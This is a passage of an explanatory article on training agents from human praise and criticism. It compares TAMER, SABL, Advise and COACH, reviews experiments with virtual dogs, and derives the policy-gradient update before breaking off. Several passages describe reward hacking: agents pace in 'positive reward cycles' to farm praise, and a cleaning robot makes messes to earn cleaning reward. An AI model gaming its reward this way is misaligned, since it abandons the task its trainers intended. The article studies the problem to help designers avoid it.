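# Learning from policy feedback: reading a trainer's comments as judgements of the agent's current policy

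## Background: agents that learn from praise and criticism

Learning from policy feedback is a way of training a robot or a software agent with a person's praise and criticism. A trainer watches the agent and comments on its actions, for example by pressing one button for "good" and another for "bad". The learning rule treats each comment as a judgement of how an action compares with what the agent usually does in the same situation. The method belongs to interactive reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which people supply some or all of the signal that an agent learns from.

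Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, pointed out that a trainer can praise or criticise an agent without programming skill or the ability to do the task. Someone who cannot fly a helicopter, for example, may still be able to judge whether one is flying well. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, call such comments evaluative feedback because they rate an action the agent has already taken. Corrective feedback also indicates what the agent should have done instead.

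Chatbot developers also train on human judgements, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes current practice as indirect and asynchronous. In the older approach, a person rewarded each action as it happened. The main methods for learning from live comments date from 2009 to 2017, and researchers tried them on small simulated tasks and simple robots.

A button press carries very little information, so what an agent learns from it depends heavily on the meaning assigned to it in the learning rule. Stating the possible meanings precisely requires a few standard definitions.

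### What an action is worth

A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is one of the things it can do there. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent receives a number, the reward, after every action. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

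G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ near 0 only the next reward matters. With γ near 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows its policy from the start, so V is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the agent picks each action. The advantage is the difference between them:

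A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is positive if the action is better than the agent's average from that state, and negative if it is worse.

A virtual dog stands in front of a flower bed with a gate on the far side. It earns 14 points for reaching the gate, loses 1 for every step and loses 10 for trampling the flowers, with no discounting. Going straight across the bed takes two steps and earns 14 − 2 − 10 = 2 points. The path along the edge takes four steps and earns 10, and a long way round takes eight steps and earns 6. These totals are the Q values of the three routes.

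Suppose the untrained dog goes across the bed 80% of the time and takes each of the other two routes 10% of the time. Then V = 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.2, and the long way round has an advantage of 6 − 3.2 = +2.8. After some training, the dog takes the edge path 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. Now V = 8.8, and the advantage of the long way round is 6 − 8.8 = −2.8.

| Route | Q | Advantage while the dog mostly tramples the bed | Advantage once it mostly takes the edge path |
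|---|---|---|---|
| Across the bed | 2 | −1.2 | −6.8 |
| Along the edge | 10 | +6.8 | +1.2 |
| Long way round | 6 | +2.8 | −2.8 |

The long way round takes eight steps in both cases. Its advantage changes sign only because the dog's habits have changed.

### Four readings of the same "good"

A trainer might press "good" the first time an untrained dog takes the long way round. Researchers have built learning rules on at least four interpretations of that press.

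The most direct way to use a trainer's feedback is to treat it as a reward and add it to any others the agent receives. Knox and Stone cite two early examples: a virtual kitchen in which the agent maximised the discounted sum of the trainer's rewards and the environment's, and Cobot, a chat-room agent that fed its users' reactions into a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The approach is practical because existing algorithms work without modification. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, grant that it has had some success, including in the control of a prosthetic arm. They say its main weakness is that the trainer must never give praise in a way the agent can exploit.

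Praising each step towards a goal can easily create a loophole. For example, a dog stands four steps from a gate on a straight path, and its trainer gives +1 for every step towards the gate and nothing for a step back. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking straight to the gate earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, and then the exercise ends. Alternating forward and backward steps forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26. An agent that maximises total discounted praise should therefore pace back and forth and never reach the gate. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

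The trainer could break this loop by scolding every backward step as hard as they praise a forward one, which lowers the value of pacing to 0.53. But they would have to scold the dog every time, and for every loop it might find. Many trainers do not do this. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, classified the habits of 227 participants and found that 125 usually rewarded correct actions and usually gave no response to wrong ones. Rewards that a programmer writes can fail in the same way. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, give the example of a cleaning robot that dirties a room to earn the reward for cleaning it again.

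TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), introduced by Knox and Stone, treats each comment as a sample of a fixed score that the trainer attaches to that action in that state, rather than as a reward to be added to others. After each comment, TAMER moves its predicted score part of the way towards the comment's numerical value. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted score. When the trainer is silent, TAMER changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped commenting once satisfied with the result.

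Knox and Stone have the agent ignore future praise because, they argue, an attentive trainer has already thought about an action's long-term effects before commenting on it. This works well on the straight path, where "forward" has a higher predicted score than "back" in every square, so the dog walks to the gate.

The problem is that TAMER treats the trainer's feedback as a fixed target. Suppose the trainer was enthusiastic at first, and the predicted score for the edge path is now 4. If the trainer later gives a single, routine +1, the prediction was 3 too high, so TAMER lowers it. The action becomes less attractive even though the trainer has just praised it. Knox and Stone partly anticipated this. They wrote that a trainer's standards probably rise as the agent improves, and they recommended learning algorithms that can follow a moving target, though they had not tested the conjecture.

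Another line of work treats a comment as evidence about which action is correct, rather than as a quantity. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) proposed Advise, a Bayesian method that uses each comment as a direct label on the policy. A "good" makes it more likely, but not certain, that the action is correct. Griffith and colleagues report that the method copes well with rare and inconsistent comments.

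SABL, or Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, is the method of Loftin and colleagues. It looks for the target policy, meaning the behaviour the trainer wants to end up with, that makes the whole history of comments most likely. Its model of the trainer has three numbers: the probability ε that the trainer misjudges an action, the probability μ⁺ of staying silent after an action that looks correct, and the probability μ⁻ of staying silent after one that looks wrong. The model gives the following probabilities:

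- "good" after a correct action: (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺)
- "good" after a wrong action: ε(1 − μ⁺)
- silence after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- silence after a wrong action: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

If a trainer praises often and seldom criticises (for example, ε = 0.1, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9), a "good" is nine times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one. The probability of silence is 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after a wrong one, so SABL can learn from silence, which TAMER ignores. This requires knowing the trainer's habits, which a variant called I-SABL infers from the comments.

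In the first of two user studies by Loftin and colleagues, people trained an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. SABL learned a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a learner that skipped steps where the trainer gave no feedback, as TAMER does, and 19% for one that treated silence as a reward of zero. But the task suited SABL, because each of the twelve places where a rat could appear had exactly one correct response out of four, so there were no partly correct actions for a trainer to encourage.

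The flower bed example does have a half-good action, the long way round, and the evidence reading has difficulty with it. The trainer says "good" to this route in the first week and "bad" in the third. SABL treats these as contradictory statements about one fact, so at least one must be a mistake. In its formulas the two cancel exactly, whatever the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻, so SABL learns nothing about the route from them.

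MacGlashan and colleagues take both comments as accurate. They read a comment as a judgement relative to the agent's current policy, and the natural measure of it is the advantage. "Good" in the first week means that the long way round is better than trampling the flowers, and "bad" in the third means that the same route is worse than the edge path. This reading also explains why a trainer might say less and less about an action the dog has mastered, since the advantage of the edge path falls to zero as the dog comes to choose it every time. Feedback that shifts in this way is policy-dependent. TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume policy-independent feedback, which stays the same for a given action in a given state however the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues ran an experiment to find out which kind people give, and they designed a method, COACH, that uses the trainer's comment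 in place of the advantage when updating the policy.

Reading comments as relative to the current policy also has drawbacks. A trainer cannot see the agent's internal probabilities, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge, and has to estimate the policy by watching what the agent does. A comment also has a definite meaning only alongside the policy that prompted it, so the "good" from the first week would be bad advice in the third. A fixed score or a label of correctness would stay valid, if trainers really gave such things.

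### Where the name comes from, and three names to watch

The phrase "learning from policy feedback" comes from *Human-Centered Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019). *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) summarises the survey's three classes of method. Interactive shaping treats the trainer's comment as a numerical reward, which a method may add up over time or, as in TAMER, use only for its immediate value. Learning from categorical feedback, which includes SABL, treats the comment as a category and allows for differences in how trainers give feedback. The third class, learning from policy feedback, includes reading the comment as a judgement of the agent's current policy.

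Later classifications are more detailed. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies types of feedback along nine dimensions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists interactive human shaping as one of twelve families of methods in which the guidance an agent receives can change during training.

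Najar and Chetouani complain that the literature has no agreed terminology, and at least three of the terms in use are likely to confuse a newcomer.

COACH is the name of two different methods. MacGlashan and colleagues' method, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, learns from praise and criticism. In the other, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, the trainer says whether to increase or decrease an action. Papers on the corrective method often use the acronym alone, as *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) does, so the surest way to tell which method is meant is to check what feedback the trainer can give.

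"Policy shaping" is the title of the paper that introduced Advise, and many writers use it as the name of the algorithm. MacGlashan and colleagues use the term for a trainer's strategy of praising a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticising it once the agent can do better, as in the example of the long way round. They state that this strategy is unrelated to the algorithm. Surveys have also used the term more broadly. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), it means any method that augments an agent's policy with human knowledge.

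"Policy feedback" is the most confusing of these terms, because two of its meanings are opposites. Li and colleagues apply it to methods that judge an action against the agent's current policy. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, use it for a signal that is 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 if it does not, and they call feedback relative to the current policy "advantage feedback". Akalin and Loutfi classify the corrective COACH as policy feedback, but elsewhere in the same survey they use the term for any comment that indicates what to do. "Correctness feedback" is a safer name for the 1-or-0 signal because the signal does not depend on the current policy, so a trainer would give the long way round a 0 in both the first week and the third.

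## Deciding what people's comments refer to

Researchers have run experiments to test whether a trainer would really praise the long way round in the first week and scold it in the third. MacGlashan and colleagues gave virtual dogs different pasts and had people comment on the same step. A series of studies led by the psychologist Mark Ho followed people's comments while a dog learned, or failed to learn, a short walk. The two teams overlap (Ho and the computer scientist Michael Littman belonged to both), and every dog moved on a small grid on a screen. Within those limits, the results clearly show that people do not use praise as a reward for the dog to accumulate, but the advantage describes their comments only roughly.

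### One step after three different histories

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The dog had three routes much like those around the flower bed. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. After every step, the participant set a slider, which the researchers recorded as a number from −50 to 50. The slider started at zero, labelled "Do Nothing", and its other labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats.

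Each dog made three trips, or episodes, from the same starting square to the goal. The researchers had scripted all three, so the comments had no effect on the dog. In the first two episodes, a participant saw only bad, only alright or only good behaviour. In the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared people's comments on its first step. A trainer with a fixed standard would rate that step the same way regardless of how the dog had behaved earlier.

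In the flower bed example, the advantage instead predicts that feedback on the long way round will depend on the dog's current policy. The advantage of that route is 6 − 2 = +4 for a dog that always tramples the bed, 6 − 6 = 0 for one that always takes the long way round, and 6 − 10 = −4 for one that always takes the edge path.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Advantage of the detour (flower-bed points) | Mean comment | Median | Standard deviation |
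|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog has improved | +4 | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright, so the dog is steady | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good, so the dog has got worse | −4 | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People gave the detour more positive feedback when it was an improvement. The three groups differed overall (p < 0.01), and the improving group differed from each of the others in pairwise tests (p < 0.01 for both, after correction for multiple comparisons). Fatigue cannot easily explain this, because everyone had watched the same number of episodes and a tired trainer would comment less, not switch from criticism to praise.

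The evidence that the improving dogs earned praise, rather than just milder criticism, is weaker. MacGlashan and colleagues used a one-sided test here, which counts only departures in the expected direction, and obtained Z = 1.71 and p < 0.05. A two-sided test with the same Z would give a p of about 0.09. The median of 24 means that at least half the group praised the step fairly warmly, so a minority must have scolded it harshly enough to pull the mean down to 9.8. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how precise the averages are.

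The steady dogs are the main problem for the advantage. People scolded these dogs for their habitual detour, and the comments differed clearly from zero even in a two-sided test (Z = −3.15, p < 0.01). The advantage also predicts the harshest comments when a good dog gets worse. Comments on the worsening dogs were negative (Z = −2.33, one-sided p < 0.05), but they were milder on average than those on the steady dogs, and the researchers could not distinguish the two statistically.

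MacGlashan and colleagues had made a looser prediction, that comments would be more favourable after bad behaviour than after alright or good behaviour, and it held. The full pattern suggests that people combined two standards. The detour is wrong in every condition when compared with the shortest path, which explains why people scolded both the steady and the worsening dogs. But it is better than walking through the green squares, and people who had just watched a dog do that seem to have given it credit for improving. Impatience may also have played a part, since participants with a steady dog had already commented on the same detour twice and seen no change. If impatience made their third comment harsher, that comment would depend on the dog's history, but not in the way the advantage does.

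People's judgements also differed from the advantage in what they assumed about the dog's later steps. The advantage of one step assumes that the dog returns to its old habits afterwards, so a dog that steps aside once and then walks through the green squares as usual may have gained nothing. People who praised the step probably took it as the start of a better route. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes this family of interpretations as rating a decision against some forecast of future behaviour. In TAMER the forecast is that the agent will follow the trainer's ideal policy, and in COACH it is that the agent will follow its current one. A participant who expected the dog to keep improving was using neither. MacGlashan and colleagues show mathematically that the advantage rewards a mediocre improvement, but they avoid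 this difficulty by assuming that the agent already behaves perfectly everywhere else.

The participants also had help that real trainers lack. Before the session, the researchers told them that previous training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" and showed them examples of each. So they had a label for the current policy as well as two episodes of evidence, and the policy stayed the same throughout. The experiment shows that people consider an agent's usual behaviour when they know it. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), a thesis by one of the co-authors, states without qualification that people's feedback is policy dependent, which is a broad claim to base on one step in one grid.

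### Praise as a message

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked the more basic question of whether people use rewards as incentives or as messages. A trainer might give a dog a biscuit as an incentive, expecting it to do whatever earns the most biscuits, or as a sign that means "yes, that was right". The two uses imply different responses to positive reward cycles, which are loops of actions that earn a net reward each time they are repeated. A trainer using incentives should avoid creating such a loop, or remove it once the dog starts to exploit it, while a trainer sending messages has no reason to worry about it.

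The dog in these experiments starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. It should walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, staying off the four garden squares. In Experiment 1a, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move from every square. They responded to each move on a slider that ran from −1 (a mild shock) through scolding, nothing and praise to +1 (treats).

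Of the 39 people, 36 created at least one loop that was rewarding overall. To avoid relying on their own arithmetic, Ho and colleagues asked each participant whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of scolding and praise to nothing. They counted a loop through the garden only if the participant's answers implied that a dog would prefer it to nothing. For example, 32 people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by three praises. The six-step loop up the path and back through the garden yielded +1.20 on average.

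One possible objection is that the word "praise" on a slider encourages people to send messages. In Experiment 1b, Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a purely verbal one (harsh scolding, scolding, praise, strong praise). The comments of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second contained loops.

Experiment 3 tested whether people would change their approach once a learner took advantage of it. The researchers ran it three times, with 180 new participants each time, and divided them among six learning programs. Four programs were designed to maximise total praise. Two of these learned by trial and error, and two planned ahead using a map of the grid. Within each pair, one started with optimistic estimates and the other with neutral ones. The remaining two programs treated each comment as evidence of which action the trainer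 considered correct, much as SABL does. One initially gave every policy equal probability, while the other gave higher probability to policies that made sense if some squares were good and others bad. Training lasted ten simulated days, and each day ended when the dog reached the house or had taken ten steps.

People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the evidence-based learners into the house. The praise-maximising learners tended to walk back and forth along the path collecting praise, and the planners, which were better at maximising, were harder to teach than the trial-and-error learners. The same pattern held whether the dogs moved at random 20% of the time or never, and also when the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on the carpet. In simulations, all six programs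 learned the task from a fixed scheme that rewarded arrival and punished backward steps and trips into the garden, so the task itself was not the obstacle.

The participants did not switch to such a scheme and kept sending the same signals to a dog that was visibly misusing them. Ho and colleagues found no overall difference in praise between maximisers and evidence-based learners in the three steps before the final one. In the first run, planners even received slightly more praise than trial-and-error learners.

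Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, explain why this habit makes sense between people. A mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing that way after he leaves and the mentor stops reading his work. If he had been writing for the praise, he should have stopped when the praise stopped. Ho and colleagues argue that he took the praise as information about good writing. On this view, a comment works best when the learner treats it as information about an action's value.

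People's comments could still be messages about whether an action is correct or about how it compares with the agent's current policy. People could train the evidence-based learners in Experiment 3, which treated comments as correctness feedback, but Ho and colleagues did not include a learner that interpreted comments relative to its own policy. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence against adding up praise, but little evidence for choosing between SABL and COACH.

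Experiment 1a shows that people also differ in what they signal. Ho and colleagues grouped participants by how similar their comments were and found two large clusters. The 15 people in one cluster praised correct moves and criticised incorrect ones. The 16 in the other praised almost any step onto a path square, including steps away from the house, and criticised steps into the garden. Another 8 people fell into smaller clusters. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same experiment, used a different measure of similarity and put 17 people in each large cluster, so who belongs to which cluster depends somewhat on the measure.

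The second habit, which Ho and colleagues call state training, fits neither correctness feedback nor a fixed ranking of actions by their value. Most of these people had understood the task, since only 5 of the 16 failed to mention the house when asked what the dog should learn. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or may have assumed the dog could tell path from garden and would generalise. If they were teaching in stages, their comments would probably change once the dog had mastered the first stage. Experiment 1a could not show this, because each dog made only one move and had no earlier behaviour to compare it with.

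### What trainers know about the current policy

Experiments 2a and 2b tested how well people can judge a dog's current policy from its behaviour, without a label. Participants watched one dog for several days and, after each day, rated its ability and how much it had improved since the day before. The dog again followed a script, although participants believed they were teaching it. In Experiment 2a, its chance of making the correct move in any square rose from 0% on the first two days to 55% on the third and 90% on the next two. On days six and seven it made no mistakes.

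In Experiment 2a, 37 participants' ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of .95 with its true chance of making the correct move, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was .93 in Experiment 2b, which had 41 new participants and a longer script. Improvement was harder to judge, with correlations of .44 in Experiment 2a and .49 in Experiment 2b. Ho and colleagues had reported a correlation of .85 for improvement in Experiment 2a in 2015, but the result from the new participants supports the lower figure.

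These figures are encouraging for COACH, but less so than they look. The scripted dog's skill was a single number that applied in every square, so a general impression of how well it was doing was enough. A real learner may be reliable in one part of the grid and hopeless in another, and the advantage depends on what it usually does in the square where it acts. The correlations were also weak for judgements of whether the dog had improved, which mattered most in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, the dog changed from one fixed route to another, which made the answer obvious.

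More recent work suggests that people see more method in an agent's behaviour than it contains. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies mostly inferred people's beliefs about a learner from the way they taught it. Teaching also changes what the learner does, which makes it hard to isolate what people have understood. They therefore showed videos of learning agents to people who could not intervene. In the first study, nine people made 264 statements while thinking aloud as they watched a simple program learn to cross a frozen lake. The most common of the four main themes, with 50 statements, was how the agent made decisions. One viewer described a system of moving one square down and one right, then two down and one right, and so on. Others thought the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward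 did not include safety.

A second study, with 34 people, two robot tasks and a more complex learning program, found the same themes. Hilpert and colleagues warn that observers may attribute deliberate strategy where there is little. This is a source of error for a method that reads comments relative to the current policy, because a trainer who mistakes three random moves for a plan will judge the fourth against a policy the agent does not have. In the first study, people who watched the videos as short clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched the full recordings, but it is unknown whether their beliefs were also more accurate.

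### Praise that fades but does not disappear

Experiments 2a and 2b also directly test whether praise for a mastered action fades to zero, as the advantage does, because the dog's behavior became perfect and stayed that way for a while.

In Experiment 2a, praise for the steps leading up to the house did fall, by about 0.03 a day on the scale where "praise" is 0.5 and "treats" is 1, but it was still 0.65 after two perfect days. Experiment 2b extended the perfect run to seven days. Praise fell by about 0.05 a day, and on the day after the run people still gave the correct steps 0.43, close to the value of "praise". At that rate, it would have taken about nine more days to reach zero.

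The scripts then sent the dog round the six-step loop. The loop's total had been +1.20 for dogs with no history. It was +0.67 after two perfect days and +0.19 after seven, which Ho and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The longer a dog had behaved well, the lower the total. The advantage predicts a change in this direction, but a fixed score or a label of correctness does not. In their 2015 report, Ho and colleagues conceded that their own model, in which a comment marks an action as correct or incorrect, did not fully explain the decline. They suggested that some people were weaning the dog off rewards.

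Put beside the slider results of MacGlashan and colleagues, the lingering praise reveals something about what the comments contain. Take a dog that always makes the same detour and a dog that always walks the correct path. In both cases the habitual step has an advantage of zero. People gave the detour −18.3 out of 50, or −0.37 on Ho's scale, and they gave the correct steps +0.43. The tasks and participants differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the opposite signs are hard to explain without some judgement of correctness. A rough description of a comment f on action a in state s would be

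f(s, a) ≈ b · C(s, a) + c · A(s, a)

where C is +1 if the action matches the target policy and −1 if not, A is the advantage, and b and c are positive weights that vary between trainers. The correctness term accounts for the scolding of steady mediocrity and the praise for steady success. The advantage term accounts for the credit people give to a bad dog that improves, and for some of the decline in praise. The formula is a way of summarising the two sets of results, which neither team fitted to its data. It also fails to explain why people were no harsher to a dog that had got worse than to a steady one.

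A decline over time could have other causes, and MacGlashan and colleagues name the obvious one, fatigue. They mention that several earlier studies had seen trainers comment less as training went on. They ran the virtual-dog experiment partly because such a decline could not show whether trainers were tired or had nothing new to say. If a well-trained agent makes a mistake, a tired trainer will probably let it pass, but a trainer who had stopped commenting because there was nothing new to say should start again.

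*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment close to this test. Students trained a TAMER agent to play the computer game Tetris, using one key for praise and another for criticism. In one group, the agent placed each piece where it predicted the most favourable comment. In a second group, it chose worse placements whenever the trainer's comments became less frequent. In a third group, the agents chose worse placements just as often, but another trainer's silences determined when. If trainers go silent because they have nothing to correct, the agents that choose worse placements should draw more comments.

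Across all participants, Knox and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how often people commented. They then looked only at trainers whose agents had become reasonably good, reasoning that people notice misbehaviour only in an agent that can behave well. That left 10, 16 and 10 people in the reactive, well-behaved and mismatched groups. The reactive group commented more often than the well-behaved group, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). With so few people, selected after the fact, the result is better taken as a hint that fatigue is not the only reason trainers stay silent, although Knox and colleagues write that they established a causal link between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention.

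In their other experiment, Knox and colleagues tested their suspicion that teachers comment less once the agent plays well, to save effort when they feel their job is done. They told 27 people that they were teaching the Tetris agent and 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups commented equally often, and the pattern over time did not differ detectably. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were more than four times as likely if the role made no difference as if it did. This is evidence against teachers deliberately saving effort. It does not separate fatigue from policy dependence, since teachers and critics would tire alike and could both judge a move against the agent's recent play.

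Experiment 3 of Ho and colleagues also allows a comparison between dogs that learned to reach the house and dogs that ended up pacing. If people praise a dog less because it is improving, praise should change differently over time for the two groups. Ho and colleagues detected no such difference in any of the three runs. This result is consistent with fatigue, or with a general habit of praising less as time passes, but also with trainers judging each step against the dog's habits. Even the pacing dogs had learned to stay on the path, and the praise in question was for steps along it, so such trainers would have had similar reasons to praise less in both cases.

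Knox and colleagues also found that praise outweighed criticism in every condition of both their experiments. This fits poorly with a literal reading of comments as advantages. The advantages of an agent's possible actions, weighted by how often it chooses them, always average zero, so praise and criticism should balance in every state and stage of training. A trainer who is slow to notice progress would give some surplus praise, because they would still be comparing the agent with a worse version of itself. Trainers would also give surplus praise if their comments partly reflected whether an action was correct, once the agent was mostly right.

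### What a designer may assume

The safest assumption is that a learner should not maximise the sum of a trainer's comments unless something else prevents loops. More than 700 people took part in the experiments by Ho and colleagues. Loops were common whether the comments were words or treatment, and people kept rewarding them when the learner exploited them. This evidence all comes from one small grid, but the grid was simple enough for people to notice the problem, and a larger task would have more loops that were harder to see.

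A designer can also reasonably assume that the meaning of a comment on a half-good action depends on when the trainer made it. Each comment should therefore be stored with the agent's policy at that time, even if the first version of the learning rule does not use it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* lists this dependence on the current policy as a property of human feedback and recommends measuring feedback values during training to detect it.

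The evidence does not justify treating a trainer's numbers as measured advantages. Zero may not mean "about average for this agent", and a perfect agent will probably keep receiving praise for some time, with effects that depend on the learning rule. Silence is not a dependable sign that the agent has mastered an action either, because how often people comment depends partly on the designer's instructions. Between their two experiments, Knox and colleagues changed the instruction from pressing a key when the agent had made a good or bad move to pressing it when the trainer felt it necessary to reward or punish. Comments became less frequent in nearly identical conditions.

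Trainers need to see enough of a policy to judge it. The clearest evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy comes from people who had a label, examples and two consistent episodes to go on. Trainers have much less to go on when the agent changes after every comment and often moves at random. Keeping the policy fixed for short stretches, with pauses between them, would bring a live session closer to those conditions, but it would make updates slower.

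A designer can also check the assumption with the intended trainers and interface before relying on it. MacGlashan and colleagues' design needs only a scripted agent and three episodes per person. Leaving out the advance labels would show whether people can infer the agent's current policy from its behaviour alone. Adding a group that sees good behaviour in all three episodes would measure how much praise people give an action with an advantage of zero. Having the agent lapse at the end of a longer session would help distinguish a tired trainer from a satisfied one.

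## Turning a comment into a policy update

COACH treats a trainer's comment as the advantage of the action the agent has just taken, and changes the policy in proportion to it. People's comments match the advantage only roughly, so users need to know which mismatches do harm. They can work out much of this from the mathematics of the update, in which some large errors in the comments cancel.

The whole derivation can use one example, a dog standing in front of three doors. The left door leads to the street, worth 0 points, the middle door to the garden, worth 4, and the right door to the kennel, worth 10. Going through any door ends the exercise, so these numbers are also the Q values. An untrained dog chooses the left door 80% of the time, the middle door 15% and the right door 5%, written (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). Its average score is V = 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.1 points. Subtracting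 V from each Q value gives the doors advantages of −1.1, +2.9 and +8.9.

### Which way to change the policy

Learning adjusts the policy's parameters, θ. The dog has one parameter for each door, its preference for that door, and a formula called softmax turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ_b exp θ(b)

Raising one preference makes that door more likely and the others less likely.

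Let J be the return the agent can expect from the start of the task. The policy gradient, ∇J, lists how fast J rises as each parameter rises, so a small step along it improves the policy. At first sight it is hard to calculate, because a change in the policy also changes which situations the agent gets into later. In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the formula needs no separate term for this effect:

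∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) is how often the agent visits state s under its current policy, with each visit discounted by γ for every step before it.

The proof starts from the definition V(s) = Σ_a π(s, a) Q(s, a). The product rule gives

∇V(s) = Σ_a [∇π(s, a) Q(s, a) + π(s, a) ∇Q(s, a)]

Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The parameters do not affect the immediate reward of a given action, so ∇Q is γ times the expected ∇V of the next state. That ∇V has the same two terms, ∇π × Q and π × ∇Q, and so does the one after it. Substituting repeatedly leaves a ∇π × Q term for every state the agent might reach, weighted by the discounted chance of being there. Summing these terms gives the theorem.

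The agent cannot work out this sum directly, since it would have to try every action in every state. It can estimate the sum from its own experience, because ∇π equals π × ∇log π:

∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(s, a) ∇log π(s, a) Q(s, a)

The inner sum is now an average over the actions the agent takes. Each time it acts, ∇log π(s, a) × Q(s, a) is one sample of that average. The logarithm comes from dividing by π, which prevents frequent actions from gaining too much weight. The untrained dog goes left sixteen times as often as it goes right, so without the division the left door would count sixteen times as much just because the dog chooses it more often.

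With softmax, ∇log π is 1 − π(a) for the door a that the dog took and −π(b) for every other door b. When the untrained dog takes the middle door, ∇log π = (−0.80, +0.85, −0.05).

### Why a comment can be relative

Suppose someone subtracts a number v(s) from every Q value in a state. The number may differ between states but must not depend on the action. The gradient changes by

Σ_a ∇π(s, a) v(s) = v(s) ∇ Σ_a π(s, a) = v(s) ∇1 = 0

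Subtracting a baseline v(s) from Q doesn't change the policy gradient. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so when one action's probability rises, the others fall by the same total, and the v(s) terms cancel. If the baseline is V(s), the difference Q − V is the advantage, which can therefore replace Q in the gradient.

For the doors, the expected change in each preference is the door's probability times its advantage (before multiplying by a learning rate):

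| Door | Probability | Advantage | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.80 | −1.1 | −0.88 |
| Middle | 0.15 | +2.9 | +0.435 |
| Right | 0.05 | +8.9 | +0.445 |

If the doors were worth 100, 104 and 110 points, the last column would be the same.

The baseline does affect how widely single updates scatter around this expected change. Sutton and colleagues recommend using the best available estimate of V, which is a sensible default but does not always reduce the variance. For the untrained dog, using advantages instead of raw values lowers the total variance of the three changes from 9.9 to 6.8. For a trained dog with the policy (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), it raises the variance from 6.6 to 8.3, because the rare visits to the wrong doors now produce large negative numbers.

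### The trainer replaces the critic

An actor-critic method splits learning between two components. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate of V, which supplies an error signal after every action:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

δ is the reward plus the value of the state the agent reached, minus the value it had expected. If the estimates of V are exact, δ equals the advantage on average. For the middle door, δ is 4 + 0 − 1.1 = 2.9.

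MacGlashan and colleagues remove the critic and put the trainer's comment f in its place. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, write the update with the logarithm:

Δθ = α × f × ∇log π(s, a)

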